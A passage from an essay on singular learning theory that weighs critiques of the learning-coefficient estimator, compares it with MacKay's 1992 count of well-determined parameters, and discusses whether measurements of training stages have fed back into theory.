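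One of Vaintrob's examples is a linear network that learns to write a large matrix as a product of two others. The theory gives a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, singular values instead tend to shrink gradually, with the i-th value roughly i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth value is 0.063 and the next is 0.04% smaller, so no natural cutoff separates large values from negligible ones. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he only outlines the calculation.

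His other example is modular addition, where a different approximation predicts the outcome of Bayesian learning well. This approximation treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy then comes from the large number of neurons, and no one singular point controls it.

Vaintrob had been more optimistic in the discussion of Skalse's post, where he thought that realistic networks had enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. One reason he later gave for doubting this is that the estimates don't level off as the theory predicts.

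Older statistics can also explain much of what the estimator does. Where the loss is quadratic, the estimate is a sum over directions in parameter space. Steeper directions contribute more, up to ½ each. In 1992 David MacKay published the same sum without the factor of ½ and called it the number of parameters that the data determine well. He used Gaussian approximations and no algebraic geometry.

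The same approach helps to explain why a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates even in large models, which Timaeus calls "a remarkable empirical fact". If the excess loss follows the gamma distribution behind the estimator, its relative spread is 1/√λ, which shrinks as the coefficient grows. With a coefficient of 100, a single independent sample is typically off by 10%, and the average of a hundred by 1%. It is still surprising that short walks explore the surroundings of a checkpoint well enough, though a strong pull towards the checkpoint makes that easier.

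MacKay's formula suggests a fair test of Vaintrob's view. Hoogland and colleagues compared the coefficient with the trace of the Hessian, in which one steep direction can count without limit, whereas MacKay's formula counts each direction as at most 1. Researchers could calculate MacKay's count at every checkpoint of the small regression transformer and apply the plateau rule to it. If this produced the same stages, they would not need the singular part of the theory for this experiment. If the coefficient showed boundaries that the count did not show, the difference would have to come from features of the landscape that curvature at the checkpoint does not capture.

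Even if the count from MacKay's formula revealed these stages equally well, the theory would still explain why researchers looked for them. The formula had been available for three decades, but the researchers who found the stages came to them through Watanabe's work.

### What measurement has given back

Chang's answer to the problem of the thermometer is that people improve theory and instrument in rounds. They start with an imperfect standard, use it to develop a better theory, and then use the theory to correct the standard. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, redefined temperature through thermodynamics, and physicists used the new definition to correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop it.

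The best-documented case of measurements of the coefficient prompting theoretical work concerns checkpoints that are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues had obtained stable estimates at such checkpoints and speculated that these describe some surface other than the loss. In April 2025, Chen and Murfet quoted this speculation and proposed a candidate for that surface.

Chen and Murfet break the distribution of text into patterns called modes, ordered by size. For example, a pair of tokens that makes up one ten-thousandth of all pairs has a mode of size 0.01, the square root of the pair's frequency. Removing the small modes gives a simplified distribution with its own loss. They prove that if the network's losses and gradients hardly respond to the removed modes, the estimates for the full and simplified distributions are close. A checkpoint that is not a minimum of the real loss may be nearer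 to a minimum of the simplified one, which contains only patterns the network has already learned. They acknowledge that this doesn't completely settle the question.

The theorem applies only if the curvature stays below γ/(nβ) everywhere the walk goes, which is a demanding condition. This limit is 30 at the settings given for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. No measured curvatures were found for large transformers, but an image classifier with 270,000 weights had a maximum curvature of about 150. A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) contributes half its proper value to the estimate, so when the theorem applies to a quadratic loss, every direction contributes less than half. The theorem helps explain why estimates are stable under a strong pull, but a strong pull also moves them further from the coefficient.

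Other work is harder to classify. Cai's paper on noise and slope is a response to the experiments, since Cai gives the studies of stages and of single attention heads as a reason to need reliable estimates over time. Kurumadani also cites the measurement papers, but as examples of how the coefficient is used. Kurumadani's bounds address an older mathematical problem, a large discrepancy between earlier bounds and some known coefficients. Larsson's process, which drifts towards lower coefficients, appeared two years after Hoogland and colleagues reported the falls. It is relevant to the falls, but a shared subject and a later date don't show that the earlier report prompted it.

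New uses of the instrument have also led to new theory. Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficient of reinforcement learning agents and, in the same paper, proved a version of the free energy formula for regret. *Patterning* takes both the coefficient and the setting for susceptibilities from the theory and uses them to choose training data.

The influence still runs mainly from theory to instrument. The measurements have changed what researchers think an estimate means, especially at a finite temperature or away from a minimum, but Watanabe's definition and his formula for ordinary Bayesian learning have not changed. A change to the theory comparable to Kelvin's would define the coefficient at a stated temperature for any checkpoint and give a law for how it changes under gradient descent. Chen and Murfet's simplified loss is a step towards that definition. The falls in the coefficient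 would be a natural first test of the law.
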